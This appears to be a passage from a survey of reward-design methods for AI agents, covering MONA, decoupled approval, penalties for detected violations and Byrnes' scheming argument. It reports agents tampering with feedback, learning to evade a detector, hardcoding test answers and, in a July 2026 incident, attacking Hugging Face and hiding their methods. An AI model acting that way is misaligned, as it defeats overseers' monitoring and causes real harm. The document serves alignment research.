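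All three tasks contained a loophole the researchers had planned, and the two with language models had only two steps. In the gridworld, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task properly. The experiments show that removing credit for later steps can prevent a multi-step hack, but they give little evidence about whether human overseers could guide an agent through a long, unfamiliar task.

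### Predicted results and observed results

A designer might try to improve approval by checking what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan task. A frozen model, which no longer learned, made the decision from the agent's summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The hidden signalling came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decision.

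Simulated results are safer when the agent's output can't influence the facts that the simulation reveals. In the shopping experiment of Liang and colleagues, ratings given after a simulated purchase made a chatbot more honest, which seems to conflict with the loan agent's case. But the chatbot's words couldn't change the features of the simulated television, while the loan agent's words were the frozen model's only evidence about the applicant.

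Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer scores an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves afterwards | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Can misjudge the action |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may predict high reward because they have noticed a hack |
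| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Has nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right one in many cases. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it, so the agent can still propose plans that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

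### Asking about an action the agent doesn't take

Timing matters as well. If the overseer scores a proposal before the agent carries it out, the action can't affect its own score, but the agent has to wait for an answer at every step. If the score comes afterwards, the action may already have changed the overseer or the device that records the score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, avoid both problems by asking about a different action from the one the agent takes. Each training step works as follows:

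1. In state s, the policy independently draws two actions, a and k.
2. The agent carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. The overseer scores k as an action in the original state s.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to the recorded score. It doesn't use the score to adjust a.

Suppose an agent can either collect an apple, which deserves a score of 1, or push the recording device, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. The agent's policy chooses each action half the time.

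| Action taken | Action scored | True score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Collect | 1 | 1 |
| Collect | Push | 0 | 0 |
| Push | Collect | 1 | 11 |
| Push | Push | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary approval training always scores the action taken, so only the first and last rows occur, and training favours pushing by 10 to 1. With decoupling, all four rows are equally common. Collecting then averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and pushing averages (0 + 10)/2 = 5, so training favours collecting by the correct margin of 1.

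In general, the recorded score is A(s, k) + c(s′), where c is the error caused by the state the agent reached. Since k and a are independent, the error is equally likely to fall on any action under review. Its average effect on the policy is zero, because multiplying every action's probability by the same factor changes nothing after normalization. The errors still make individual updates noisier.

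Decoupling protects against a biased instrument better than against a persuaded overseer, because the proof requires the error to be the same whichever action the overseer scores. If the agent persuaded the overseer that pushing the device was a good idea, the extra 10 points would apply only to questions about pushing. Pushing would then average 5 and collecting 1. The method would also fail if the agent fixed every recorded score at the same number, because the scores would then carry no information.

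Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks records the feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing them. The researchers counted an attempt as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true value by more than 10. Two of the training methods each had a version based on policy gradients and another based on Q-values.

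| Training | Attempts with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-values | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-values | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval with one-step credit. Agents trained that way tampered when they met the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling further reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate to 6%, the same as for an agent with secure feedback that only bumped into the blocks by accident. But the approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from the true reward, so the simulated overseer had far better foresight than a person would have in a new situation.

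### What the overseer can't foresee

Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement also applies to approval, because the agent won't learn a brilliant strategy that looks bad to its overseer. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which expert players at first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move.

In Go, the objection is decisive because the rules define winning exactly and an agent can't fake a win. In a business or a codebase, an incomprehensible plan with excellent measured results may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer can't easily tell which. Avoiding some hacks then means giving up some discoveries. Designers can adjust this tradeoff by giving credit for the next few steps and using approval only for what comes after, as in the gridworld, or by making approval slower and more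 careful during training.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that MONA's drawbacks outweighed its benefits for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited damage. They recommended more monitoring instead and presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems. Agents have since caused real damage outside their tests. This weakens the reason for waiting, but it doesn't show that MONA would work on such agents.

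MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the stored answers, and a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single bad step is usually easier to spot than a plan spread over many. This is plausible only if the steps are small. If one step is a 2,000-line script, the overseer has to judge a whole plan at once.

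Richard Ngo objected to myopic training in 2020, arguing that a model may learn its own goals that extend beyond the current step. Farquhar and colleagues concede that although MONA removes training's incentive for multi-step hacking, it can't guarantee that the agent won't do it for some other reason.

### Rewarding results and penalising detected violations

A more common mixture rewards the result and subtracts a penalty when a monitor detects a broken rule. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses when this gives an agent reason to break the rules. Let R be the reward for completing the task, h the chance of completing it within the rules, v the chance of completing it by breaking them, d the chance of detection and P the penalty. If a detected violation still keeps the task reward, violating pays when

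(v − h) × R > d × P

The left side is the expected gain from the violation, and the right side is the expected penalty. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) traces this condition to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime.

Suppose the reward for success, R, is 1, the agent succeeds 60% of the time when it follows the rules and 95% of the time when it breaks them, and the monitor detects 10% of violations. Breaking the rules raises the expected reward from success by 0.35. If the penalty for a detected violation is 2, the expected penalty is 0.20, so the agent does better by breaking the rules. If the penalty is 5, the expected penalty is 0.50, which exceeds the gain.

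But an agent may also be able to hide what it does. Suppose hiding it lowers the agent's chance of success to 90% and its chance of being detected to 2%.

| Behaviour | Expected reward, P = 0 | P = 2 | P = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Violate openly | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Violate and conceal | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The larger penalty stops open violations, so a developer who looked only at the monitor's reports would see a great improvement. But the best policy is now to violate the rules in secret. Following the rules becomes the best policy only when the penalty exceeds 0.30/0.02 = 15, or 45 if the task is impossible within the rules. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches the same general result in a mathematical model of training. When an agent isn't confident of solving a task, a penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating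 if concealment reduces the agent's reward by less than the penalty would and still leaves it with more reward than honest work.

In the apple-collecting simulation, Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. They then added its output to the ordinary reward as a penalty and ended the attempt whenever the detector was confident that the agent was tampering. The agent still had a lot to gain from tampering, and it eventually learned to tamper in ways the detector didn't recognise. It tampered in 84% of attempts, compared with 78% for agents trained without the detector, and went undetected in 46%. When the true reward was secure and the agent had little to gain from tampering, adding the same detector reduced tampering from 6% to 2%.

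### Larger penalties, smaller gains

Developers can set the penalty as high as they like, unlike courts, whose fines are limited by what people can pay. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence survives attempts at concealment and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen. If the agent can erase the evidence, the chance of detection, d, falls to zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

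Large penalties also affect honest agents. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts, a penalty of 50 lowers an honest agent's average reward by 0.50, to 0.10. If the penalty is above 60, the agent scores better by doing nothing than by trying, just as a walking robot with a heavy torque penalty does best by standing still.

*hacktrace* (2026) measured this drawback for agents that write code. Its training reward subtracts a multiple of a detector's score, and two detectors gave honest, working code average scores of 0.34 and 0.14. At a weight of 10, the usual one in its comparisons, honest work would lose an average of 3.4 or 1.4 points of reward. With one detector, penalizing only the part of a score above 0.5 resulted in honest passes on 17.1% of attempts, compared with 6.2% when the full score was penalized, but more cheating remained late in training.

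Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same economics to auditors and note that a stronger penalty for violations can weaken an auditor's reason to inspect. If violations become rare, most inspections find nothing, and an auditor rewarded for finding violations may stop looking.

Reducing the gain from a violation avoids some of these problems. Hochberg considers withdrawing the reward for cheating and rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved, and Gans and Holden similarly suggest credit for stopping. In the example with a penalty of 5, a concealed violation on an impossible task is worth 0.80, so the reward for an honest report must be higher. But if the developer gave 0.85 for every report that a task is impossible, an agent with a 60% chance of solving a task would do better to call it impossible. The developer should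 therefore reward only true reports, which requires knowing which training tasks are impossible.

### Rules as prices

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that these schemes have a deeper fault. Under a rule against revealing private messages, closing a deal should be no reason at all to reveal them. A penalty is only a reason against revealing them, which a large enough gain can outweigh even if detection is certain. Developers can set the penalty high enough for the tasks they train on, but a deployed agent may face larger gains.

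Training also penalizes a violation only when someone notices it. An agent that always follows the rule and an agent that breaks it only when no one would notice therefore both receive no penalties. If some training tasks can be completed only through an unnoticed violation, the second agent earns more reward.

Baum and colleagues apply this to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, in which an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets couldn't be exploited in the intended way. About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked. According to Gans and Holden, many already had the answers they needed but expected a check on how they got them, and looked for ways to defeat it. There was no such check, but expecting to be caught led these agents to hide their methods rather than follow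 the rules.

The incident shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how often. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their argument establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. Training might still produce agents that always obey, for instance because a simple rule is easier to learn than one with hidden exceptions. Baum and colleagues also claim that no behavioural test can confirm that an agent will always obey. This is harder to rebut, because a model that behaves well when it seems to be unobserved may have recognised the test.

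For rules that no gain should outweigh, one recommendation is to make violations impossible instead of penalizing them. An agent without write access to the tests can't edit them, however much reward it would gain. This works only for violations that a designer can specify in advance and block without also blocking the task.

### Whether outward behaviour is enough

Steven Byrnes extends the worry to nearly every reward covered so far. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on visible actions or the state of the world. This includes action-based rewards, outcome-based rewards, and an overseer's approval of a proposed action. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

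Byrnes argues that an agent in training will sometimes break a rule unnoticed and earn reward for it. As this happens repeatedly, the agent comes to treat undetected rule-breaking as good in general. He expects the agent to eventually start scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. His main subject is a future AI that learns much as the human brain does, but he thinks the argument applies equally to language models if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning.

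MONA partly addresses this problem, because scheming usually requires early steps that help only later, and MONA gives those steps no credit for the later benefit. But a lie that succeeds within a single step still earns approval, and Byrnes claims that an agent can generalise from small successes to large ones. An incentive diagram can't show whether networks learn to generalise this way.

The evidence so far is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then checks which one the model tries to please. They used it to track how reward-seeking changes during reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and didn't find the effect. One negative result on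 one model doesn't refute Byrnes, whose prediction concerns more capable systems, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable answers always produces reward-seekers.

Byrnes instead proposes computing part of the reward from what the agent is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, he compares this to a fear of spiders. If the brain raised an alarm only when a spider was in view, people would learn to close their eyes. Closing them doesn't help because the alarm also responds to the belief that a spider is nearby. He suggests that pride and sympathy work similarly and help explain why many people follow rules when nobody is watching.

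A reward based on an AI's internal activity would need a program that reads that activity correctly, and training could teach the network to change the reading instead of the behaviour. Hochberg's analysis of 266 published training runs suggests that this is a practical concern. Some trained models appeared harmless when tested with probes, small programs that read a network's internal activity. Probes detected some of the missed problems when applied to a frozen network that processed the same models' outputs. Other failures appeared only in checks of the models' behaviour.
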